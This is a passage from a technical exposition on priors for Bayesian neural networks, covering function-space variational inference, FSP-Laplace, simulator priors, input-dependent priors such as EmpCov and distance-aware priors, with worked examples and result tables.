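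$$\frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{(x, y) \in B} \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(y \mid f(x))\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\mathbf{f}_B, \mathbf{f}_M) \,\|\, p(\mathbf{f}_B, \mathbf{f}_M)\big),$$

where $B$ is a small batch of training examples and $M$ is a set of random measurement points. The vectors $\mathbf{f}_B$ and $\mathbf{f}_M$ hold the function's values at the two sets of inputs.

In theory, the weight $\lambda$ on the KL term should be $1/n$ for $n$ training examples. Sun and colleagues used $1/|B|$, where $|B|$ is the batch size, because a KL computed at a few points underestimates the full one, and a larger weight helps reduce overfitting. With 50,000 examples and batches of 500, their weight is 100 times the theoretical value. It also makes the strength of the prior depend on the batch size.

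The network's distribution over outputs has no formula, so the method has to estimate the gradient of the KL term from samples. Tran and colleagues warn that this estimate can be inaccurate in high dimensions, and their matched Gaussian prior beat the method on most regression benchmark datasets. They also tried matching priors by minimizing KL, including with Sun's gradient estimator, and found that the match improved for a few iterations and then got worse.

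### Why the divergence is usually infinite

The KL divergence between two distributions over functions is the supremum, over all finite sets of measurement points, of the KL between the distributions of function values at those points. In the one-unit example, the network always satisfies $f(10) = 8 f(3)$, so all its probability lies on a line in the plane of pairs $(f(3), f(10))$. A Gaussian process gives that line probability zero, so the KL is infinite whatever the standard deviation of $v$.

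A network with a million weights has the same problem, although it may take more than a million measurement points to expose it. *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (Burt, Ober and colleagues, 2020) shows that, under quite general conditions, the KL divergence between a parametric model and a Gaussian process is not a useful objective, and that it is infinite for most Gaussian process priors of interest. A training run with a hundred points usually reports a finite number, so the fault is easy to miss, much as an improper posterior is. But that number depends on the points chosen, and there is no finite quantity for it to approximate.

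Sun and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the function values for stability when they used Gaussian process priors. With noise of variance $\gamma$ on both distributions, and the best-matching $v$ from the table, the KL at 3 and 10 is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\log \frac{1 + \gamma}{\gamma} - \frac{1}{1 + \gamma}\right).$$

This is 1.8 at $\gamma = 0.01$, 4.1 at $\gamma = 10^{-4}$ and 6.4 at $\gamma = 10^{-6}$, and it grows without limit as the noise shrinks. Without noise, the 2-Wasserstein distance between the same two distributions is 1. It measures how far probability mass has to move, so it stays finite even when the distributions don't overlap. Matching priors by Wasserstein distance therefore avoids the problem.

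### Three repairs

**The prior can also be defined by a network.** If the prior and the approximate posterior are distributions over the weights of the same network, the KL between the distributions over functions can't exceed the KL between the weight distributions, which is finite for the usual Gaussians. It can be much smaller. For example, two weight distributions that differ only in the order of the hidden units may be far apart in weight space, but their function-space KL is zero because they define the same distribution over functions. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rudner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) builds a scalable method on this inequality. The drawback is that the prior over functions is again whatever a weight distribution implies, so the modeller can't simply write down a kernel.

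*Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference* (2024) keeps the Gaussian process but adds a small constant to the variances of both distributions in the KL divergence, much like $\gamma$ above. This version needs two Gaussians, so Cinquin and Bamler approximate the network by a function that is linear in its weights. The objective is now well defined, but the modeller must also choose the constant, which changes the divergence from 1.8 to 6.4 in the one-unit example.

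A prior can penalise implausible functions without computing a divergence. It multiplies an ordinary Gaussian prior on the weights by the Gaussian process density of the network's outputs at the measurement points, raised to some power. The extra factor is bounded, so the result is a proper prior over the weights, by the same argument as for the clipped Dirichlet prior.

Lee, Koo and Kim (2026), in *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction*, added a function-space prior to a network that predicts how a ship's position, speed and course change from moment to moment. They used 20 to 50 measurement points, so the extra computation was negligible. In ten-minute forecasts for 40 test journeys near New York, the average position error was 3.03 km with only the weight prior, 2.80 km with measurement points spread over typical ship states, and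 2.66 km with points concentrated on turns and decelerations. The standard deviations across journeys were 1.7 to 2.0 km, so the experiment can't really establish which placement is better. The negative log-likelihood did not improve.

### FSP-Laplace and the weak mode

Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *FSP-Laplace*, develop the penalty idea into a full Laplace approximation. A Laplace approximation begins at the most probable setting, but a distribution over functions has no density to maximise. They use a weak mode instead. A function $f^*$ is a weak mode if, among small balls of equal radius around functions, the ball around $f^*$ has at least as much probability as any other in the limit of shrinking radius. Under technical conditions, minimising the following objective over functions gives a weak mode of the Gaussian process posterior:

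$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid f(x_i)) + \frac{1}{2} \lVert f - \mu \rVert_k^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the prior mean. The norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_k$ belongs to the kernel and is large for functions that are implausible under it. Cinquin and colleagues restrict the search to functions that the network can represent. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the result is a weak mode of the correspondingly restricted posterior.

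The norm has no general formula for a network, so they estimate it at a set of points $C$ as

$$\big(f(C) - \mu(C)\big)^\top K(C, C)^{-1} \big(f(C) - \mu(C)\big),$$

which is never larger than the true value. With $\mu = 0$, $\alpha = \ell = 1$ and points at 0 and 1, the function $\sin(\pi x)$ gets a penalty of zero because it is zero at both. Adding a point at 0.5 raises the estimate to 8.8, which multiplies the prior weight of that function by about 0.012. To stop the network hiding its oscillations between fixed points, the method draws new ones at every step:

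1. Train the network on the labels plus half the estimated squared norm, with a small fresh set of points each time.
2. Replace the trained network by its linear approximation around the final weights $w^*$. The objective is then quadratic in the weights for Gaussian noise, and the penalty defines a Gaussian prior on them.
3. Compute the curvature at $w^*$ using a much larger set of points, which the method needs only once.
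4. Invert the curvature, leaving out directions with almost no curvature until the predictive variance at those points is no larger than the prior variance.

Step 2 is necessary because the exponential of the unlinearised objective often can't be normalised over the weights, in part due to the rescaling symmetries described in earlier sections. For a network with a million weights, the matrix in step 3 would have $10^{12}$ entries, so the algorithm uses matrix-vector products and never builds the matrix. The open-source software package *laplax* (Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) includes the method.

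The main experiments used two problems for which a good kernel is known. The first was forecasting atmospheric carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, with a well-known combination of kernels. The second was inferring currents in the Gulf of Mexico from drifting buoys, with a kernel consistent with the physics of fluid flow. The table gives the mean squared error (lower is better) and the log-likelihood (higher is better).

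| Method | CO₂ error | CO₂ log-likelihood | Currents error | Currents log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSP-Laplace | 8.9 | −6,015 | 0.0169 | 0.28 |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 38.4 | −13,595 | 0.0184 | −35 |
| Ordinary Laplace | 28.3 | −16,140 | 0.0320 | −126,845 |
| Gaussian process | 35.7 | −2,124 | 0.0131 | −0.51 |

FSP-Laplace clearly beat the other networks on both problems. The plain Gaussian process had a better likelihood than FSP-Laplace on carbon dioxide, where all the networks underestimated the noise, and a smaller error on the currents. A modeller with a good kernel and a small dataset should try the Gaussian process first.

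The image experiments are better evidence about measurement points. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, Cinquin and colleagues enforced the same kind of prior at either uniformly random images or images of handwritten Japanese characters. Classification accuracy was the same either way, at 98.9% on MNIST and 90.9% on FashionMNIST. But the Japanese characters made the model's uncertainty better at detecting images from outside the training distribution, with detection accuracies of 97.7% and 99.4%, compared with 89.5% and 79.7% for random images. Ordinary Laplace scored 90.7% and 80.1%. Random pixels look nothing like real images, so enforcing the prior on them had little effect on the images used to test detection.

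### A prior from a simulator

Engineers often have a rough simulator of the system they want to model, and its output can serve as a prior on functions. In *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, Treven, Sukhija and colleagues (2025) add two random functions together:

$$f(x) = g(x, \varphi) + h(x),$$

where $g$ is the simulator, $\varphi$ its uncertain physical parameters, and $h$ a draw from a Gaussian process that covers whatever the simulator leaves out. For a pendulum, $\varphi$ includes the mass and length, and $h$ stands for friction and air resistance. The method, SIMPEL, works as follows:

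1. Choose random measurement points and add the training inputs to them.
2. Draw many values of $\varphi$ from plausible ranges, run the simulator at the points for each, and add a draw of $h$.
3. Fit a Gaussian to these vectors of function values.
4. Train several networks together. Each step moves their outputs towards the data and towards the fitted Gaussian, while a repulsion term keeps the networks from all becoming the same function.

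Suppose that at some input the simulator's average output is 2, with a standard deviation of 0.3 from the uncertain parameters and 0.4 from $h$. The prior there has a standard deviation of 0.5. One measurement of 3, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, moves the estimate to 2.5, and many measurements would move it close to the data. Without $h$ and with $\varphi$ known exactly, no amount of data could correct the simulator.

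Treven and colleagues tested SIMPEL on a pendulum, gene expression in single cells, a greenhouse and a racing car, using a simple simulator to learn the behaviour of a more detailed one. It did best or joint best on all four systems, with the clearest advantage when data were scarce. Dropping $h$ made no difference on three of the systems but worsened its results on the pendulum when data were plentiful. They then used SIMPEL to teach a radio-controlled car to reverse into a parking space by drifting. Learning took about half as many trials with the simulator prior as with a generic function prior. By the tenth trial, the car with the simulator prior parked almost perfectly, while the car with the generic prior was still driving away from the target.

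The gain depends on having a simulator that gets the main behaviour right, and the Gaussian fit in step 3 can distort what the simulator implies. If a modeller doesn't know which way round a motor is wired, the simulated output at some input might be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and never close to 0. The fitted Gaussian has mean 0, so it gives the highest probability density to a value the simulator never produces. In a test of this kind, Treven and colleagues found that the Gaussian fit could represent only one of the two possibilities. They used it in all their main experiments because it worked well enough there, but recommend a more flexible estimator when the simulator has several distinct outcomes. That estimator had the slowest training steps of those they compared, taking about four times as long as the fastest.

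## Letting the prior depend on the training inputs

Several of the priors described so far depend on the training inputs, including the Jeffreys prior, the noisy Dirichlet prior of Kapoor and colleagues, and any function-space prior with training inputs among its measurement points. Since a prior is supposed to come before the data, this dependence needs a justification.

### Why a prior may use the inputs

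A classifier or regression model only predicts labels for given inputs, so Bayes' rule can condition every term on the inputs. With training inputs $X$ and labels $\mathbf{y}$, it becomes

$$p(w \mid X, \mathbf{y}) = \frac{p(\mathbf{y} \mid X, w)\, p(w \mid X)}{p(\mathbf{y} \mid X)}.$$

The prior in this formula is $p(w \mid X)$, so it can depend on the inputs but not on the labels, as Marek and colleagues state. The usual Gaussian prior is the special case that doesn't depend on the inputs.

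A prior can depend on the training inputs without counting any data twice, because the likelihood is the probability of the labels given the inputs and the weights, not the probability of the inputs. A prior fitted to the labels does count them twice, as the section on other weight priors described.

This shows that an input-dependent prior is allowed, but not that a particular kind of dependence is sensible or that the model will behave consistently when more inputs arrive.

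### What happens when another input arrives

In the model $y = wx + \varepsilon$ with noise variance 1, let the prior on $w$ have mean 0 and variance equal to the average squared training input. With one example, $y = 2$ at $x = 1$, the prior variance is 1 and the posterior mean is 1, as in the first section. Adding the input $x = 3$ without a label raises the prior variance to $(1 + 9)/2 = 5$. The posterior mean, which is also the prediction at $x = 1$, then rises from 1 to 1.67 even though there is no new label.

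The posterior now also depends on the order of the data. Suppose the label at $x = 3$ is 6. Updating on both examples at once gives a posterior mean of 1.96. Updating on the first example and then using that posterior as the prior for the second gives 1.82, and doing the same in the reverse order gives 1.98. Under an ordinary fixed prior, all three would be equal.

The differences are small here because two labels determine $w$ fairly well. In a direction of weight space that the labels don't constrain, the posterior equals the prior, so it depends entirely on which inputs the modeller counted.

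The inconsistency comes from setting the variance by an average. In the noisy Dirichlet prior, each input contributes its own factor, so we can multiply in a new example's factor along with its likelihood, and the order of the examples doesn't matter (though an unlabelled input still changes the model). A prior whose variance is set by an average can't be split into one factor per input, so no model in which the inputs are independent draws, given $w$, could produce it.

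A modeller can avoid the problem by choosing the inputs that define the prior once and keeping them fixed. Updating in stages then gives the same result as updating on all the data at once. The alternative is to recompute the prior and refit the model to all the data whenever new data arrive, which takes a lot of computation for a large network.

### When unlabelled inputs should change the predictions

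In the example above, an unlabelled input changed the predictions only because of how the prior's variance was defined, but sometimes an unlabelled input is evidence about the labels. Suppose a dataset has two classes that form separate clusters, with many labelled points from one class and hardly any from the other. An unlabelled point far from the known cluster probably belongs to the other class, so its position helps to locate that class's cluster.

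Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, work out when this kind of inference is justified. A prior-data fitted network is a transformer trained on a large number of simulated datasets. Given labelled rows and a new input, it approximates the posterior predictive distribution in one pass, without training on the new dataset. The prior is the process that generates the simulated datasets.

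Each simulated dataset comes from a task, which consists of an input distribution $p_X$ and a labelling rule $p(y \mid x)$. The prior is separable if the input distribution and the labelling rule are independent under it. Given labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a new input $x$, the posterior density of a task is proportional to its prior density times

$$p_X(x) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_X(x_i)\, p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

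Under a separable prior, the factors involving $p_X$ carry no information about the labelling rule and cancel when we average over input distributions. Under a non-separable prior they remain, and even the test input is evidence about the labelling rule, which changes the prediction.

An ordinary Bayesian neural network implicitly makes the separable assumption. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, point out that the classical model treats a new test input as fixed, so the input doesn't change the posterior. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, used this property deliberately. They generated realistic tables of inputs and labelled them using a neural network whose weights they drew independently of the inputs, so they could compute the correct answer by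 sampling the weights given only the labelled rows.

Kobialka and colleagues also give a formula for the difference that the new input makes. Let $\mathrm{Cov}$ be the covariance over tasks, given the labelled examples, and let $m(x)$ be the average of $p_X(x)$ over the same tasks. Then counting the new input as evidence changes the predicted probability of label $y$ by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(p(y \mid x),\, p_X(x)\big)}{m(x)}.$$

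Consider two equally likely tasks whose inputs are either 0 or 1. In the first, the input is 0 80% of the time and every label is positive. In the second, the input is 0 20% of the time and every label is negative. Before any labels arrive, a model that ignores the input's evidence about the task gives a positive label a probability of 0.5. If the new input is 0, the covariance is 0.15 and $m(0)$ is 0.5, so the correct probability is $0.5 + 0.15/0.5 = 0.8$. One more unlabelled 0 raises it to 0.94.

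The benefit can be large when the prior is right. In a synthetic problem with two clusters in unknown positions and only two labelled rows, adding 1, 8 or 32 unlabelled rows lowered the best achievable loss by 11%, 34% and 38%. The gain was much smaller on real data. Kobialka and colleagues trained a network to use unlabelled rows and tested it on 150 classification datasets with between 16 and 96 labelled rows each. It averaged 73.3% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for the same network without unlabelled rows and 77.9% when the extra rows came with their labels. Shuffling each column of the unlabelled rows separately removed the gain, which suggests that the network used relations between columns.

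A coupled prior can also make predictions worse. Suppose the true inputs and labels are independent standard Gaussians, and the prior contains only two tasks. The first has the correct labelling rule, but its inputs are centred on 2.45 instead of 0. The second has the correct inputs, but its labels are centred on 2. As the data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the second task, because its error in the labels is smaller than the first task's error in the inputs. The model therefore predicts labels worse, even though the prior contained the correct labelling rule. A separable prior avoids this because it also includes a task with both the correct inputs and the correct rule.

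It also matters who chose the inputs. When an algorithm picks the next input to measure in an experiment, its choice gives no information about the labelling rule, but a coupled prior still makes the input count as evidence about that rule, as if it had been drawn from nature. Kobialka and colleagues show that most current networks of this type have non-separable priors. They don't yet know whether non-separability helps or hurts those networks in practice.

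### Weights that the training data never test

The best-known input-dependent prior for Bayesian neural networks addresses a failure on corrupted images. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) compared networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with networks trained by MAP. On clean CIFAR-10 test images, a Bayesian ResNet-20 was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the MAP network. On the most heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the MAP network.

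They trace much of this failure to weights that have no effect on the training predictions. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, which the network receives as 0. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel is multiplied by 0 for every training image, so it doesn't affect the likelihood. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior is the same as its prior. Each network sampled from the posterior then has a random weight there, whereas MAP training picks the weight's most probable value, which is 0 for a zero-centred Gaussian prior.

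The difference affects predictions only when the pixel is nonzero. Suppose a hidden ReLU unit receives a total input of 1 from the rest of an image, noise gives the corner pixel the value 5, and the pixel's weight $w$ has a standard Gaussian prior. In the MAP network $w = 0$, so the unit outputs 1. In the Bayesian network the unit's input is $1 + 5w$, and the ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, so the average output is about 2.5. Without the ReLU, the positive and negative errors would cancel and the average would still be 1. In a classifier, if the pixel value is large enough, the random weights can determine which class each sampled network predicts.

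Izmailov and colleagues prove the same result for any linear dependence among the inputs. If every training input satisfies $\sum_j c_j x_j = c_0$, then a matching combination of each hidden unit's weights and bias keeps its prior distribution. For a convolutional layer, the condition applies to the small patches that the filters cover instead of the whole image. Shifting a digit therefore does little harm, since its patches look the same as before, whereas adding noise to every pixel breaks the dependence.

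They checked this on MNIST by adding noise in chosen directions. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least hurt the Bayesian network's performance but hardly affected the MAP network's. Noise along the 50 directions in which they vary most affected both networks about equally.

The table gives test accuracy for a fully connected network trained on MNIST, with three ways of fitting it.

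| Test images | MAP | Mean-field variational inference | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

The method closest to the exact posterior did worst on noise and brightness corruptions. Mean-field inference does better because its independent Gaussians can't represent the prior's full spread along a general combination of weights. This advantage disappears for a single pixel that is always black, because an independent Gaussian can match the prior on each of that pixel's weights exactly. Deep ensembles avoid the problem because they average MAP solutions.

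Avoiding this problem depends partly on the initial weights. Without weight decay, a weight that never affects the predictions during training stays at its initial value. Izmailov and colleagues found that networks trained this way were still fairly robust because initial weights are usually small, but that larger initial weights made them less robust to most corruptions.

Small datasets cause the same problem on clean images, because a few examples leave many directions untested. With 50 training digits, the MAP network reached 66.4% accuracy and the Bayesian network 53.4%. With 1,000 digits, both reached about 90%.

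Changing the shape or scale of the prior did not solve the problem. Laplace, Student-t and other priors still did poorly on Gaussian noise, brightness and fog. Cold posteriors helped with some kinds of noise but improved results little on average.

### EmpCov

The remedy that Izmailov and colleagues propose is a prior called EmpCov, short for empirical covariance. It has a small variance in the directions that the training inputs don't test:

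1. Subtract the mean from each input feature, so that the features average zero over the training set.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of the inputs, $\Sigma = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$. For a convolutional network, use the patches that the first layer sees.
3. Give the weights into each first-layer unit the prior $\mathcal{N}(0, \alpha \Sigma + \epsilon I)$, where $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive floor that keeps the prior proper.
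4. Keep ordinary Gaussian priors on all the other layers.

The prior variance of the weights is $\alpha \sigma^2 + \epsilon$ along a direction in which the training inputs have variance $\sigma^2$. The weight on a pixel that is black in every training image therefore has variance $\epsilon$, so that pixel has almost no effect on the output of the sampled networks, as in the MAP network.

EmpCov improved accuracy on most corruptions for a fully connected network on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where it was about as accurate as a deep ensemble. For a convolutional network on MNIST, it raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise, which sets random pixels to black or white.

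This prior did not help that network much with brightness or fog corruptions. Both shift the average pixel value, and when every pixel shifts by the same amount, a filter's output changes by that amount times the sum of the filter's weights. Izmailov and colleagues therefore tried a second prior that pushes this sum towards zero. It greatly improved accuracy on brightness and fog, but not on Gaussian noise. Each of these priors corrects for a particular kind of corruption, so the modeller has to guess which kinds to expect.

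EmpCov also assumes that the directions in which inputs vary most are the ones that matter for the labels. Izmailov and colleagues give the example of digits written on many different wallpapers. Most of the variation comes from the wallpaper, so the prior would favour weights that respond to it over weights that respond to the digit. They saw a similar effect when they added ten pixels that encoded the class of every training image but not of the test images. EmpCov lowered a fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%, because the misleading pixels varied a lot in training and so got large weights.

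The experiments used small networks because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo requires a lot of computation. Even with EmpCov, the Bayesian network did worse than MAP training on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

### A change of prior or a change of inputs

Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, show that EmpCov can be rewritten without an input-dependent prior. If we leave out the floor $\epsilon$, we get the same distribution over functions by multiplying every input by $\Sigma^{1/2}$, the matrix square root of the covariance, and using a standard Gaussian prior on the weights. This transformation squares the standard deviation of the inputs along each principal direction, so 0.1 becomes 0.01 and 2 becomes 4.

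Input-dependent priors are very common in this sense. Standardising a patient's age, as recommended earlier, divides it by the standard deviation $s$ of the training ages. A standard Gaussian prior on the weight of the standardised age is the same as a Gaussian prior with variance $1/s^2$ on the weight of the original age. Standardising inputs is therefore a choice of prior, though most people who do it probably don't think of it that way. It works in the opposite direction to EmpCov, because it allows larger weights on inputs that vary less.

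Wang and Aitchison find it surprising that EmpCov only matches deep ensembles, since Bayesian networks are attractive partly because they should handle corrupted inputs better. Their alternative, ShiftMatch, adjusts the activations at every layer so that their mean and spatial covariance over a batch of test images match those of the training images. On the most corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it improved the performance of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples by 24.6% and of an ensemble by 12.4%. It beat both EmpCov and ordinary deep ensembles, but the comparison is uneven because only ShiftMatch uses a batch of corrupted test images. It also needs the images in that batch to be corrupted in roughly the same way, which is plausible for a faulty camera but not for a single unusual photograph.

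### One unused input under three priors

In linear regression, we can calculate the effect of the prior exactly. Let $y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \varepsilon$ with noise variance 1. The second input is 0 in every training example and 5 at test time. The training labels don't depend on $w_2$, so its posterior is the same as its prior, and the second input adds $5^2$ times the prior variance of $w_2$ to the predictive variance.

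A standard Gaussian prior has variance 1, so the extra predictive variance is 25. Under EmpCov with $\alpha = 1$ and a floor of 0.0001, it is $25 \times 0.0001 = 0.0025$. The third prior is the g-prior, which Arnold Zellner proposed for regression in 1986. Up to a scale factor, it gives the weights the distribution $\mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma^{-1})$, where $\Sigma$ is the input covariance. It is meant to give every direction in input space the same effect on the outputs, whatever its scale. Here the variance of $x_2$ is 0, so its inverse is infinite and so is the extra predictive variance.

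The last column of the table covers a less extreme case, in which $x_2$ is $0.1$ in 50 training examples and $-0.1$ in the other 50, and is uncorrelated with $x_1$. The labels then carry a little information about $w_2$.

| Prior | Extra variance at $x_2 = 5$ if $x_2$ was always 0 | Extra variance at $x_2 = 5$ if $x_2$ was $\pm 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 25 | 12.5 |
| EmpCov, floor 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
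| Zellner's g-prior | Infinite | 24.8 |

EmpCov and the g-prior both depend on the training inputs but not the labels, yet they shift the uncertainty in opposite directions relative to the standard Gaussian prior.

Strictly, the g-prior is undefined in the first case, because $\Sigma$ has no inverse. Treating it as a flat prior on $w_2$ gives an improper posterior, as with the ridges in the section on improper priors. Adding the floor of 0.0001 before inverting makes the prior proper, but the extra variance is 250,000, which comes entirely from the floor.

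In this example, the standard Gaussian and EmpCov priors give the same average prediction, because the posterior mean of $w_2$ is 0 under both, and only the reported uncertainty differs. Izmailov and colleagues note that in linear regression, averaging over the posterior gives the same mean prediction as the MAP estimate. In a neural network, the ReLU units turn the spread in the weights into errors in the average prediction too, which is why EmpCov could improve accuracy.

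Whether the small variance is right depends on what $x_2$ is. If it is a corner pixel that lit up because of sensor noise, the label doesn't depend on it, and a variance of 0.0025 is sensible. If it is the dose of a drug that no patient in the training data had taken, a model with the EmpCov prior will predict with near certainty that the drug has no effect, and the standard Gaussian would be much more useful to a doctor. EmpCov and the g-prior both tie the labelling rule to the input distribution, but EmpCov assumes that an input that varies little has little effect on the label, while the g-prior assumes that a unit change in such an input has a large effect.

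Wang and Aitchison suspect that the g-prior is most appropriate when informative features have very different scales, and that EmpCov is most appropriate when low-variance directions are probably uninformative, as in images. Slavutsky and Blei also consider an input that stays constant in training, but they want the model to become less certain when that input varies at test time. Their prior depends on the test input as well as the training inputs.

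## Priors that widen away from the training data

The EmpCov prior makes sampled networks give similar predictions along directions in which the training inputs don't vary. Many modellers instead want a model that becomes less certain as an input moves away from the training data. Such a model needs a rule for when an input counts as far from the data, and the designs in this section use different rules.

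One test of these priors is whether uncertainty responds to data. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that epistemic uncertainty should fall as a model observes more data and should be highest when there is none. Without data, that high uncertainty can only come from the prior or from an equivalent penalty in the loss.

The second test is whether all the predictions come from one distribution over functions. If they do, the prediction at one input can't depend on which other inputs are queried with it. A Gaussian process passes because adding a second input to the covariance matrix doesn't change the variance at the first.

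### Wide outputs at noisy inputs

Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, make artificial novel inputs by adding noise to the training inputs. For each example $(x, y)$ they draw $\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian, and minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\big[\log p(y \mid x, w)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_\mu^2) \,\|\, q(f(\tilde{x}))\big).$$

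The first term fits the label at the real input. The second term replaces the usual KL penalty on the weights. It pulls the distribution of the function's value at the noisy input towards a wide Gaussian centred on the original label. Only the last layer has random weights, so $f(\tilde{x})$ is Gaussian and the second term has a closed form.

The region that counts as away from the data therefore begins about one noise width from the training inputs. Hafner and colleagues assume that uncertainty enforced near this boundary will spread to everything beyond it, but this depends on the architecture. In the earlier one-unit network, $f(x) = v \max(0, x - 2)$, a standard deviation of 1 at $x = 3$ becomes 8 at $x = 10$, so the uncertainty spreads. But if a second unit switches on only at $x = 10$ and no noisy input reaches that point, neither term of the loss affects the unit's output weight, which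 keeps the uncertainty it had at the start of training.

The main experiments use active learning, in which the model chooses which examples to label next. One experiment predicted flight delays in minutes from eight input variables. Training started with 10 labels and added 10 at a time. Networks with the noise-contrastive prior had much better test likelihood than those without it, whose likelihood got worse as they overfitted. The prior reduced the error at every noise size Hafner and colleagues tried.

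With all 700,000 training labels, the prior no longer helped. The Bayesian neural network had an error of 24.59 minutes without the prior and 24.71 with it, and the likelihoods were the same. Both errors were lower than the best published error of 26.57, but the prior can't explain that improvement.

The design passes the second test, since one distribution over the weights produces every prediction, but it does less well on the first. The loss averages the likelihood over the examples but does not divide the penalty by their number, so the prior's influence doesn't shrink as data accumulate. As an extreme case, suppose that all the labels are at one input, the input noise is negligible, and the label noise and $\sigma_\mu$ are both 1. The epistemic variance that minimises the loss is then 1, however many labels there are. Under an ordinary prior with variance 1, a thousand labels would reduce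 it to 0.001.

Real inputs are more spread out, but the same conflict arises wherever noisy inputs land among real ones. If the training inputs lie evenly between 0 and 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, only about 4% of the noisy inputs fall outside that range. A modeller can reduce the conflict by lowering the weight on the penalty.

### A weight prior that depends on distance

Detommaso, Gasparin and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors*, change the prior on the weights according to the input. When the model predicts at $x^*$, the prior is

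$$p(w \mid x^*, X) = \mathcal{N}\big(0,\; (\sigma_0 + d(x^*))^2 I\big), \qquad d(x^*) = e^{\phi} \min_i \lVert h(x^*) - h(x_i) \rVert.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the output of the trained network's last hidden layer, so $d$ is a scaled distance to the nearest training example in feature space. At the training inputs $d$ is zero and the prior is an ordinary Gaussian. The modeller can therefore sample the usual posterior once and then, for each new input, give more weight to the samples that are more plausible under the wider prior.

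The scale $\phi$ determines how quickly uncertainty grows. Detommaso and colleagues chose the value that brings the network's predictions on misclassified validation images closest to equal probabilities for all classes. They found that misclassified images tend to be far from the training set.

They then tested whether the model's uncertainty separates familiar images from novel ones. The table gives the percentage chance that the model is more uncertain about a random novel image than about a random familiar one. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

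| Training images | Novel images | Variational inference | With distance-aware prior | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 87.9 | 96.3 | 90.6 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 70.3 | 99.7 | 91.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.7 | 95.2 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.7 | 91.0 | 90.9 |

The prior helped a lot where the original model was overconfident and hardly at all elsewhere. The pattern was the same on five regression datasets with a gap cut out of the training data. The prior made little difference on four of them and greatly improved results on the fifth, where variational inference had failed completely.

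This design does not define a single distribution over functions. An example is the straight-line model with the label 2 at $x = 1$, noise variance 1, $\sigma_0 = 1$ and $d$ equal to half the distance between raw inputs. At $x = 1$ the distance is zero, so the prior variance is 1 and the predicted mean is 1. At $x = 3$ the prior standard deviation is 2, the posterior mean of $w$ is 1.6 and the predicted mean is 4.8. But every line through the origin is three times as high at 3 as at 1, so under any single distribution over such lines, a mean of 1 at $x = 1$ requires a mean of 3 at $x = 3$.

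A joint prediction for both inputs uses the larger distance for both, which moves the prediction at $x = 1$ from 1 to 1.6. Detommaso and colleagues acknowledge that joint and separate predictions differ, and use separate ones because they think most applications need those. Separate predictions are reasonable for flagging unusual photographs one at a time, but they would be a problem for planning a route or a course of treatment, where the uncertainty about several predictions has to be combined.

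The reweighting can also break down in large networks, and they list its instability as a problem for future work. If the data leave 1,000 weights undetermined, so that their posterior is the prior, widening the prior standard deviation by 10% reduces about six billion samples to an effective sample size of one. The prior also doesn't widen if the network maps a novel image to nearly the same features as a training image, because the feature distance $d$ is then close to zero.

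### Weights that vary with the input

Karaletsos and Bui (2020), in *Hierarchical Gaussian Process Priors for Bayesian Neural Network Weights*, also give each input its own weights, but they draw all of them from one Gaussian process. Each unit in the network has a short random vector, and each weight has a code $c$ made from the vectors of the two units it connects. The covariance between weight $c$ at input $x$ and weight $c'$ at input $x'$ is

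$$k_w(c, c')\; k_{\text{aux}}(x, x').$$

With a squared-exponential $k_{\text{aux}}$, the weights are almost the same at nearby inputs and almost independent at distant ones. Labels therefore affect the weights only near the training inputs, and elsewhere the weights return to their prior. The lengthscale of $k_{\text{aux}}$ determines how far from the training inputs this happens.

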